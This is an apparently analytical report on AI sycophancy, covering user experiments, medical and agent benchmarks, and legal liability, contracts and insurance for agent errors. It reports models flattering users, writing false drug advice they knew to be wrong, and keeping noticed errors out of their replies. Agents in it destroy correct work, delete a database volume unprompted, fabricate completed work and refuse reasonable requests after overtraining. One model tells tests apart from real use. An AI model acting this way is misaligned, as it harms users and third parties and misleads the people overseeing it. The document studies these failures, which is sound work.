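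Three experiments with 2,405 people measured how sycophantic replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the others did and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it.

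Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgment. Warning users that an agent can make mistakes may therefore do little to make them more careful.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. They also concerned personal quarrels. An accountant checking an agent's figures has better evidence and may be harder to mislead.

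### A medical error from request to harm

Medicine provides a clearer test because researchers can establish whether a model can identify the user's error. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Earlier work had found that all five models they tested could match the names almost perfectly. They asked each model to write a letter telling people that one version had new side effects and that they should take the other instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so the letter would be false.

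"When Helpfulness Backfires" tested whether five models would write a message telling people to avoid one drug and take another, when both names referred to the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the message for all 50 drugs. Llama3-8B complied in 47 cases, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant, refused in 21. When the request said that the model could refuse and reminded it to recall the drug names first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained why in 94 percent of cases. So these two models had the knowledge to refuse but did not use it until prompted. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

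The paper gives the example of a patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen and asks why acetaminophen is safer. A compliant model invents some reasons. If the patient simply switches, nothing bad happens. But suppose the patient takes the "safer" painkiller every day and adds Tylenol when the pain gets worse. Two 500-milligram tablets of each, four times a day, come to

2 × 2 × 500 × 4 = 8,000 milligrams,

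which is twice the usual daily maximum for an adult and enough to risk serious liver damage. The answer matched what the patient already believed, so the patient had no reason to ask a pharmacist. One sentence saying that the two are the same drug would probably have prevented the overdose.

Chen and colleagues measured the models' replies, not injuries, and there is less evidence for the later steps. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* lists unsafe self-treatment and delays in seeing a doctor among the likely routes to harm. Agreement can itself harm people with some mental illnesses. A person with an obsessive fear of catching HIV from a door handle needs to learn that the fear is unfounded, and a model that responds as if the fear were reasonable can reinforce it.

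### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Two Stanford researchers repeated the original tests for 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had become stronger, according to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian news report. A study by UNESCO and University College London found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established facts about the climate, as BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports.

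Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its report on the model's testing, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. This and the Stanford researchers' findings could both be right, because a developer compares a model with its predecessor on tests it chooses, and the Stanford researchers used other tests and models from several companies. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

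### From answers to actions

An agent can act on a user's mistake directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it. Only a few studies have tested this, all of them recent. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing tests. The suggestion was worded confidently, as in "I think the issue is in...", but it was not an order, so the agent was free to ignore it. The table shows how far scores fell on three of the tests, as a share of each model's original score.

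| Model | Customer service | Fixing software bugs | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 21% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 11% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 34% |

For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro normally completed 67 percent of the command-line tasks, but only 36 percent when given the bad suggestion. The ranking of the models is rough because, in these tasks, each Gemini model received suggestions it had generated itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from a Gemini model.

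In customer service conversations, the simulated customers asked for something reasonable but added a false belief, for instance that upgrading to business class would solve their problem. The private reasoning of the three Gemini models usually identified the mistake, but in 23 to 34 percent of the conversations where it did, the replies never mentioned it. The customers had instructions to accept a correction, so mentioning the mistake would often have been enough.

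Agents also sometimes restated the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis. A reviewer reading the agent's record could easily mistake this for an independent diagnosis that confirmed the suggestion. The agents that failed tended to adopt the suggestion early, so they did much of their later work on a false premise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that memory and feedback, which help an agent adapt to its user, also allow small concessions to accumulate over many turns.

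Suppose a shop owner wrongly tells an agent that customers who haven't ordered for a year have closed their accounts. The agent deletes their records, cancels their subscriptions and reports that the customer list is clean. Each step is consistent with the one before, so comparing the steps would not reveal the error, and somebody has to question the owner's original claim to find it.

Checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion can help. When Wu, Li and colleagues told agents to always follow the misleading suggestion in the software tasks, the agents still solved 50 to 61 percent of them, because they could run tests and correct themselves. A general warning about misleading suggestions also reduced the damage in many cases. The warning shrank the drop in Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance on command-line tasks from 47 to 18 percent, but did not make the model better at fixing software bugs.

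### Undoing work that was correct

An agent can do more damage by accepting false blame for a problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which an agent's earlier work was correct, but a message or file wrongly blamed that work for a later fault. The agent could not get the information needed to check the claim, so the sensible response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The researchers then tested whether anything that had worked before now failed. These are the results for seven models.

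| Model | Accepted the blame, at least in part | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 23% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 69% | 60% |

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault and asked the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the site needed the setting for secure connections and that there was no replacement, but it deleted the setting anyway, cutting those connections off. Three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate's provider to check. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to do damage after finding evidence that the work was correct, so a reviewer cannot assume that an agent that cites the right facts will act on them.

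The rate of damage also depended on the program that ran the model. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27 percent of runs in one coding program and 43 percent in another. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 damaged work in 42 percent of runs on average across four programs. A written rule requiring agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this rate to 13 percent. A block on irreversible commands, lifted only when the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the command, reduced it to 12 percent.

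All the accusations in the test were false, so an agent that never changed its work would have got a perfect score. But that agent would also leave real faults unfixed when users reported them.

Agents may also report success too readily, which pleases the user and removes a reason to check. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra fabricates completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, and was less likely to lose data or make unauthorized transactions. False reports and destructive actions have causes other than sycophancy, so these improvements don't show that the model defers less to users who are wrong. Neither Wu, Li and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues tested GPT-6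 Astra.

### What a reviewer would miss

None of these agent tests measured how many errors a human reviewer would catch. An invented example shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors misses 10. If the errors all match her view and she catches only 20 percent, she misses 40.

| | Errors unrelated to her view | Errors that match her view |
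|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Caught | 40 | 10 |
| Missed | 10 | 40 |
| Missed, by her own estimate | 10 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes she believes she catches 80 percent of errors in both cases. If she has caught 10, she will infer that there were 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 in total and that she missed two or three. The agent is as inaccurate as before, but from her records it now looks four times as accurate, so she might reasonably check less.

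Real agents will make errors of both kinds. If a share *s* of the 50 errors match her view, the number she misses is

50 × [0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8 × *s*] = 10 + 30*s*.

If half of the errors match her view, she misses 25. A company that compares agents only by their error rates could therefore choose the wrong one. An agent that made 150 errors unrelated to her view would leave 30 uncaught, fewer than the 40 left by the sycophantic agent, which made 50 errors. The extra corrections would take time, but she would correct each error before it did any harm.

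Assuming that a reviewer misses 80 percent of errors is generous to the reviewer, given how few of the dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. Two reviewers who each independently catch 20 percent would together miss 64 percent, or 32 of the 50 errors. They would miss more if they shared the belief that produced the errors.

### Why satisfied users do not correct it

Companies normally improve a product when customers complain or leave, but a customer who has missed 40 errors and thinks the agent is excellent will do neither. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct sycophancy, because people prefer sycophantic models and return to them, which gives developers little incentive to change. A developer that made its model more candid might lose customers to a competitor whose model agrees with them.

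The people an AI system harms may also have no say in how it is rated. In the experiments on personal conflicts, only the user rated the chatbot, not the other person in the quarrel. Similarly, if an agent cancels a stranger's gym booking, its user may well be delighted, but the stranger does not rate the agent.

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is some evidence that users can notice sycophancy and get it corrected. Users complained, and OpenAI acted within days. But that model's flattery was obvious, and milder flattery would be much harder to notice. Buyers can also put pressure on developers when they can measure results. A company will quickly notice if an agent's changes break its software, whatever the agent reported, but it may never learn that a market forecast was wrong because the agent repeated the chief executive's opinion. Some harm from sycophancy has already led to lawsuits,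 but people can't sue over errors they haven't noticed.

### When an agent should defer

Much of what looks like deference is part of an agent's job. Users often know things that an agent doesn't, and many choices are theirs to make. If a company prefers an older database because its staff understand it, an agent that keeps arguing for a newer one is a nuisance. An agent that overrides its instructions whenever it disagrees could also be dangerous. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume on its own initiative, and more deference to its written rules would have prevented that.

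Training against sycophancy can go too far. Chen and colleagues trained two models on 300 examples of refusing illogical drug requests. On a new set of cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100. But when the researchers gave the models 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled only 15 and Llama3-8B only 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals, but a doctor would probably not want an assistant that refused at least a quarter of reasonable requests. Claude Sonnet 5 has a milder form of the problem, being less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

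The difference is largely between a user's choices and a user's factual claims. A user can decide to delete an old database, but saying that a backup exists doesn't make it true. If the agent finds no backup, it can report this and ask for confirmation before deleting anything. The user may still go ahead, which is legitimate if the data belongs only to them. When the database also holds a neighbor's business records, as in the mock-juror experiment, the user's confirmation is not enough, because the neighbor hasn't agreed to the deletion.

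## Who pays for a sycophantic error

A user who loses money because an agent agreed with their mistake usually has a weaker claim than one whose agent made the mistake itself. The shop owner, for example, wrongly told an agent that customers who hadn't ordered for a year had closed their accounts. Suppose the cancelled subscriptions cost her $20,000. If she sues the developer, its lawyers can use against her the fact that she proposed the deletion, that the agent went along with it, and that she accepted its report that the list was clean.

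### Fault, causation and reliance

In a negligence claim, the owner must first show that the developer was careless. The agent did what she asked, and the mistake concerned her own business, which she knew far better than the developer. She could have caught it by looking up one customer's payments. She would need to name a precaution the developer should have taken, such as making the agent check a user's claim against the records available to it before deleting anything.

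She must also show that the precaution would have made a difference. An owner who was already sure of herself might have overruled an agent that objected. Suppose a less sycophantic version of the agent would have pointed out the mistake in 70 percent of such cases, and that she would have listened 80 percent of the time. The chance that she would have avoided the loss is then

0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent,

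which is just enough, because a civil court asks what is more likely than not. If the better version would have spoken up in only 60 percent of cases, the chance falls to 48 percent and she normally recovers nothing.

Reliance matters when the shop owner's claim rests on what the agent told her. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada because the chatbot gave him information that he didn't have and had no reason to doubt, whereas the shop owner supplied the false information herself. The agent's agreement may have made her more confident, as it did for the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but a court would struggle to separate that from the confidence she started with. Her case would be much stronger if the agent wrote that it had checked the accounts and found them closed, because that is a new statement of fact that she could reasonably rely on.

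### The driver on the beach

Even if she wins on all three points, a court may reduce her damages for contributory negligence, meaning her own share of the fault. LexisNexis' *Liability defences* explains that in England the defendant must prove that the claimant failed to take proper care and that this helped cause the harm. Goudkamp and Nolan, who have studied how the rule works in practice, note that the reduction is often as much as 50 percent. Contributory negligence is never a complete defense, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

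In the Taskforce's example, an AI system suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A private driver who knows of the likely hazard takes the route anyway, and the car gets stuck. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a finding of contributory negligence "would seem appropriate" if he claims the cost of recovering the car. If that cost is £2,000 and the court puts half the blame on him, he gets £1,000.

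Now suppose the driver says he has heard of cars sinking there, and the AI replies that the sand is firm and the stories are exaggerated. In this case he has not simply ignored a hazard, because he asked about it and the developer's own product told him it did not exist. He also has better evidence on causation, since his question suggests that he would have taken the road if the AI had confirmed his fear. A court might cut his damages by a quarter instead of a half, leaving him £1,500. That figure is a guess, and it would be too generous if he had driven past a warning sign.

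The AI's reply contradicts the driver's doubt, but it can still be sycophantic if the model gave it because he obviously wanted the short cut. If he had proposed the beach himself, his position would be closer to the shop owner's, and the court would probably reduce his damages further.

The Taskforce thought commercial users were more likely than private users to be found partly at fault. Its examples of such fault include ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. The second example is hard to apply to sycophancy, because an error that matches the user's belief doesn't look like an error to them at first.

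### The case for calling it a design defect

The opposing theory is about the developer's choices rather than the user's mistake. Developers decide which signals to reward in training, and they could have reduced sycophancy. They knew that their models tended to agree with users, because researchers had published evidence of this well before 2025. On this view, the shop owner's false statement is an ordinary event that a safe product should handle, as a car should handle a driver who brakes late.

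American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, and many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California lets a claimant use either test. If she uses the risk-benefit test and shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. This helps her considerably when the developer holds all the test results.

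An ordinary user probably doesn't expect an assistant to endorse a statement that its own records contradict. But the more often newspapers report that chatbots flatter people, the more easily a developer can argue under the consumer-expectations test that consumers expect flattery.

The risk-benefit test suits sycophancy better because researchers can measure the alternatives. A claimant could, for example, argue that the written rule Mao and colleagues tested was an inexpensive alternative design. The developer could reply that a less agreeable model has drawbacks too, such as refusing reasonable requests, as Chen and colleagues found.

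A separate claim, failure to warn, requires a danger that the developer knew or should have known about and that users would not recognize for themselves. ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes, but the notice omits what users would need to know, that a mistake is more likely when they reveal what they think. The claim is weakest on causation, because the claimant usually has to show that a better warning would have changed what she did. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it often wouldn't, but if warnings don't work, that is a reason to demand a safer design.

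### Raine, Garcia and Florida's suit

Three lawsuits have come closest to testing this theory, and all three concern chatbots.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old boy, his mother's complaint focused more on humanlike characters that made him dependent than on agreement with false beliefs. The company argued that the characters' words were protected speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

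The judge distinguished between an app's design and the ideas it expresses, but sycophancy is hard to classify as one or the other. It results from training, which is a design choice, but a user encounters it only as words. If a claimant objects to one answer, the defendant is likely to raise the free speech defense. She has a better chance if she can show that training rewarded agreement regardless of the subject.

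The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege sycophancy more directly. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had designed it to create dependence through memory, humanlike manners and heightened sycophancy. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

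This is the harshest form of the argument that the user was at fault, and a jury will probably find it less persuasive when the user was a distressed child than when the user runs a business. The case was apparently still undecided in December 2026. When Florida sued OpenAI that June, it cited the parents' allegations, not any court's findings.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes ten claims, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. It alleges that Altman personally chose ChatGPT's features and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. Florida has to allege that he was personally involved because running a company does not by itself make someone liable for its wrongs.

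The complaint calls sycophancy a "design feature" that keeps people talking and so produces subscriptions and training data. Its best example is Allan Brooks, who became convinced over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Like the driver in the altered example, he raised doubts, but when he asked whether the theory was real or just role-play, ChatGPT told him it was real. A former OpenAI safety researcher later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent.

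Other parts of the complaint are weaker. It cites a newspaper's finding that ChatGPT says yes about ten times as often as no, but yes is the right answer to many questions. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as though this described the model that Raine and Brooks used, but OpenAI was describing only an update from late April 2025. Raine died about two weeks before that update was released, and Brooks's conversations took place in May, after it was withdrawn. GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic in both periods, but a claimant has to prove a defect in the version that caused the harm, and the admission doesn't do that.

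The design-defect claim itself focuses on self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline. The proposed alternative design is a chatbot without the harmful features and with more safety testing. OpenAI will probably argue that this is too vague. A specific change to the training signal would be a stronger proposal.

OpenAI has set out some likely defenses in federal suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. It has argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one victim has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

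Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge sent the state's own suit back to a Florida court in September 2026. Later that month the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its models, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The suit still appears to be at this early stage.

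Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates its users. They also mention bad tax advice and agents that act against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

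### From injury to financial loss

These cases would help the shop owner less than their number suggests. Raine and Garcia concern deaths, and product liability exists mainly for injuries and damaged property. In most states the economic loss rule would probably defeat her design-defect claim before a court considered how the developer trained the agent.

Consumer protection law covers lost money, but often only a small part of it. Under the Florida act that the attorney general relies on, courts generally measure a buyer's damages as the difference in value between the product promised and the product delivered. The owner lost $20,000, but if she paid $20 a month for the agent, a year's fees come to only $240. The state can also seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, but those penalties would not repay her.

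Some of the difficulties plaintiffs face in the chatbot cases would be smaller with an agent. OpenAI can argue that a gunman's decision, not ChatGPT, caused the deaths at the university, but when an agent deletes records, no later human decision comes between its action and the loss. The free speech defense is also weaker, because deleting a file does not obviously express an idea. If a court accepts that a chatbot app is a product, it will find it hard to deny that a coding agent is one.

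The evidence would carry over best. Internal messages about why a developer rewarded user approval, or released a model that testers had doubts about, would be as useful to a business that lost data as to a bereaved family. If the families obtain such documents and they become public, later claimants will have less evidence to gather themselves.

### Three users

A consumer who loses only money will probably bear the loss. Suppose someone tells an agent that a payment isn't taxable, the agent agrees and files the return, and the tax office imposes a $3,000 penalty. The tax office will collect from the taxpayer, and few people would sue a developer over $3,000. A physically injured consumer has a better claim. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over medical advice that he says led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI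 Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His claim is stronger because his injury is physical and because a court is less likely to blame a patient than a doctor for trusting a medical answer.

Doctors and lawyers have a duty to check an AI's answer, so its agreement with them is a poor excuse for a mistake. If a doctor types in a suspected diagnosis, the AI agrees, and the patient receives the wrong treatment, the patient can sue the doctor or the hospital without proving anything about how the developer trained the model. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes a public hospital trust that remains liable to the patient for a faulty diagnostic tool but may seek a contribution from the developer. That contribution will probably be small if the doctor could have found the error with a routine test. Florida's complaint presents lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings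 as let down by ChatGPT, but the courts that fined them treated the lawyers as at fault.

The third user is a company whose agent harms someone who never saw the agreeable answer. A manager at a building firm tells its agent that a trailer beside the site has been abandoned. The agent has a photograph showing the owner's telephone number, but it agrees and orders a scrap dealer to remove the trailer, which belonged to a neighbor and was worth $20,000. The firm will almost certainly have to pay. As Whittaker notes, the Taskforce expects a careless user to be liable for foreseeable harm. A firm that has someone else's property destroyed can often be liable even for an honest mistake.

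The neighbor may also have the best design-defect claim of anyone in these examples. She did not propose the removal, rely on the agent or approve its work, and she never accepted the developer's terms. She has lost a physical object, so the economic loss rule does not bar her claim. But she has little reason to sue the developer when the firm can pay, so the dispute about sycophancy will be between the firm and the developer.

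| User | Evidence that would move some of the loss to the developer | Evidence that would keep it with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | A log in which the user raised a doubt and the AI dismissed it | A specific warning that the user read and ignored |
| Doctor or lawyer | A report of a check that the AI never made and that a competent colleague would also have believed | A routine check that would have exposed the error |
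| Company | Tests before release showing that the agent often acted on users' false claims | A setting that required confirmation, which the company had switched off |

Logs can help either side because they record both an AI system's false assurances and what the user already knew. If a driver typed that he had heard of cars sinking, the developer can use that message to show that he knew of the danger.

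The firm could also ask an expert to repeat the task. Suppose the agent orders the trailer's removal in 80 of 100 runs when the manager says it is abandoned, and in 10 of 100 when he only asks what to do about it. The manager's statement then probably caused the error, which shows that the agent was sycophantic but also that the manager triggered the error. The expert could then give the same false statement to a less sycophantic version of the model. If that version orders the removal in only 30 of 100 runs, the developer's choice of training probably mattered as well. Both tests require the exact version of the model that the firm used, which the developer may have withdrawn long before the case reaches court.

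## How contracts and insurance move the cost

The contract between developer and customer usually limits what the developer can owe, so a dispute over an agent's training may never reach expert testimony. Suppose a small software company has paid $200 a month for a coding agent for more than a year when the agent deletes the company's database. The company spends $40,000 rebuilding it and loses $60,000 in profit, a total loss of $100,000.

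### What the customer could recover

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, the standard terms for Cursor, a customer can recover at most what it paid in the six months before the incident, or $100 if that is more. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the period is 12 months. ConductAtlas records a cap of 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, for OpenAI's business customers. For Google's Gemini API, it records a cap of 12 months' payments, but Google may choose to supply the service again instead.

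| Terms | Most the company could recover | Loss it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $1,200 | $98,800 |
| Anthropic | $2,400 | $97,600 |
| OpenAI (business) | $2,400 | $97,600 |
| Google (Gemini API) | $2,400 | $97,600 |

The caps depend on what the customer has spent, which has little to do with how much damage an agent can do. If the agent deleted the database in the first week, when the company had paid $50, the company could get at most $50 from Anthropic. To raise the cap to $100,000, the company would have to spend about $8,300 a month with Anthropic or $16,700 a month with Cursor. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, and companies that have signed Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* are bound by that agreement instead.

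The company would probably recover less than the cap. Anthropic excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, which rules out the $60,000 and perhaps the $40,000. It also supplies its services "as is", so the company would need to show that Anthropic had done something wrong. Few companies would pursue $2,400 under these terms, because they would have to go to a private arbitrator, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else, and couldn't join a class action.

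There is a case for such caps, which are common in software contracts. The customer knows what its data is worth and can back it up. If the developer covered every loss in full, it would have to raise its prices, and careful customers would pay for careless ones. But a cap also weakens the developer's reason to take care. In the earlier example, a $300 precaution by the developer reduced the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss by one percentage point. With a cap of $2,400, the precaution saves the developer only

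1% × $2,400 = $24

a year. A rich developer with a low cap therefore has the same weak incentive as a judgment-proof one.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. They also require users to supervise the agents in a way that suits the task, including by "reviewing actions and communications". This is a lot to ask, given that Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw. If an agent buys the wrong thing, OpenAI tells users to raise the error with their bank or payment provider. If a reporter's agent bought $31.43 worth of eggs under these terms, the reporter would have to persuade a bank that the purchase was unauthorized, despite having given the agent the means to pay.

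Cursor's customers bear the risk of automatically executed code. They gain little by switching automatic execution off, because they also bear the risk of relying on the agent's suggestions. Cursor added a warning to this effect in June 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*), ten months before the PocketOS deletion.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer some customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone else sues the customer for infringing intellectual property, such as a copyright, by using the AI system or its output. The indemnity doesn't cover other claims, such as when a customer's agent destroys a stranger's property. OpenAI gives no indemnity for test versions of its products.

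The indemnities that customers give in return can be broader. Anthropic requires customers to cover third-party claims related to their inputs, with no cap, and nearly everything an agent does is related to something the customer typed. Suppose a company's agent arranges for $100,000 of a neighbor's equipment to be scrapped. If the neighbor sues Anthropic, Anthropic may ask the company to pay all $100,000, whereas the company could probably recover no more than $2,400 from Anthropic if it were the one sued. The company would have a reasonable defense, because California courts are reluctant to read a general clause like this as making one party cover the other's active carelessness.

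Anysphere asks its users to indemnify it if they break its terms, which forbid sending it certain legally protected data, such as medical records. An agent that searches files on its own, as the one at PocketOS did, might send such data without the user's knowledge.

### When the terms do not apply

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The neighbor, Hugging Face and the customer at the top of the gym's waiting list never accepted a cap, so a cap cannot reduce what they recover. PocketOS may have had no contract with Anthropic either, because it used Claude through Cursor. If so, it could sue Anthropic for its full loss, but probably only in negligence or product liability, where the economic loss rule would be a serious obstacle.

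Courts also refuse to enforce some liability caps against people who agreed to them. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or deliberate injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that a company cannot limit its damages for a deliberate wrong either. Clauses that excuse gross negligence often fail too, which is one reason Delta accused CrowdStrike of it. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million.

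An agent's error rarely involves deliberate wrongdoing by its developer, so the liability cap will usually limit what a business customer can recover. ConductAtlas records that OpenAI's business terms already exempt gross negligence and willful misconduct from the cap, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect these exceptions to cost it much.

Injured people and consumers have more protection. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and its terms with consumers must be fair. British law also requires many standard terms between businesses to be reasonable. But Anthropic's British business customers contract under Irish law, so they may have to rely on Irish rules instead.

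### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors that its contractual caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over the actions of rogue agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (September 2026) described a prospectus for the company's stock market listing, which warned that customers and users might bring such claims. Anthropic also considered it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they legally bind the person who deployed it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had compared an agent to a hammer, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

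Anthropic published its filing a month later. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages and include the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". A severe incident could also exceed the capacity or expertise of the whole insurance industry, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

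Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and they have little reason to keep the list short, so these warnings are poor evidence of how likely the harms are. The remark about caps is more informative because it concerns the company's own contracts and is awkward to admit. A customer's lawyer could quote it, but it does not prove that any particular cap is invalid.

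Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this and its uncapped indemnities in the same filing. Anthropic's customer indemnity covers copyright claims, including claims over training data, so its one uncapped promise to customers concerns a kind of risk that has already cost more than its insurance covered.

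Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests with those of people "materially affected by our conduct". Those people include anyone its agents harm, but Delaware law gives them no right to sue if the directors get the balance wrong.

### Which insurance policies might pay

If neither the law nor a contract moves the loss to the developer, the customer's own insurer may still pay. Most businesses bought their policies before agents were common, so coverage for an agent's error often depends on wording that wasn't written with agents in mind.

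| Policy | What it usually covers | An agent's error it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people and damage to their physical property | The neighbor's scrapped equipment |
| Cyber | Restoring data and replacing lost income after an attack, and often after a system failure | The deleted database |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims against a technology company over faulty service | The rental companies' possible claims against PocketOS |
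| Professional liability | Clients' claims over careless professional work | A wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepted |

Insurers may have grounds to dispute claims under both general liability and cyber policies. General liability insurance covers accidents, and some courts have held that a deliberate act is not an accident even if the person was mistaken about the facts. A firm that ordered the removal of equipment it wrongly believed was abandoned might therefore have no cover. If an agent deletes a database using a valid password, a cyber insurer could argue that there was neither an attack nor a failure because the system worked as designed. Cyber policies also often exclude income lost in the first hours of an interruption, so they may not cover all the income lost during a weekend outage.

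Insurers also dislike this uncertainty, because they may have to pay for risks they never priced. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard ISO forms are used in much of the American market, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for a company's products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so a business has to check whether its policy includes one.

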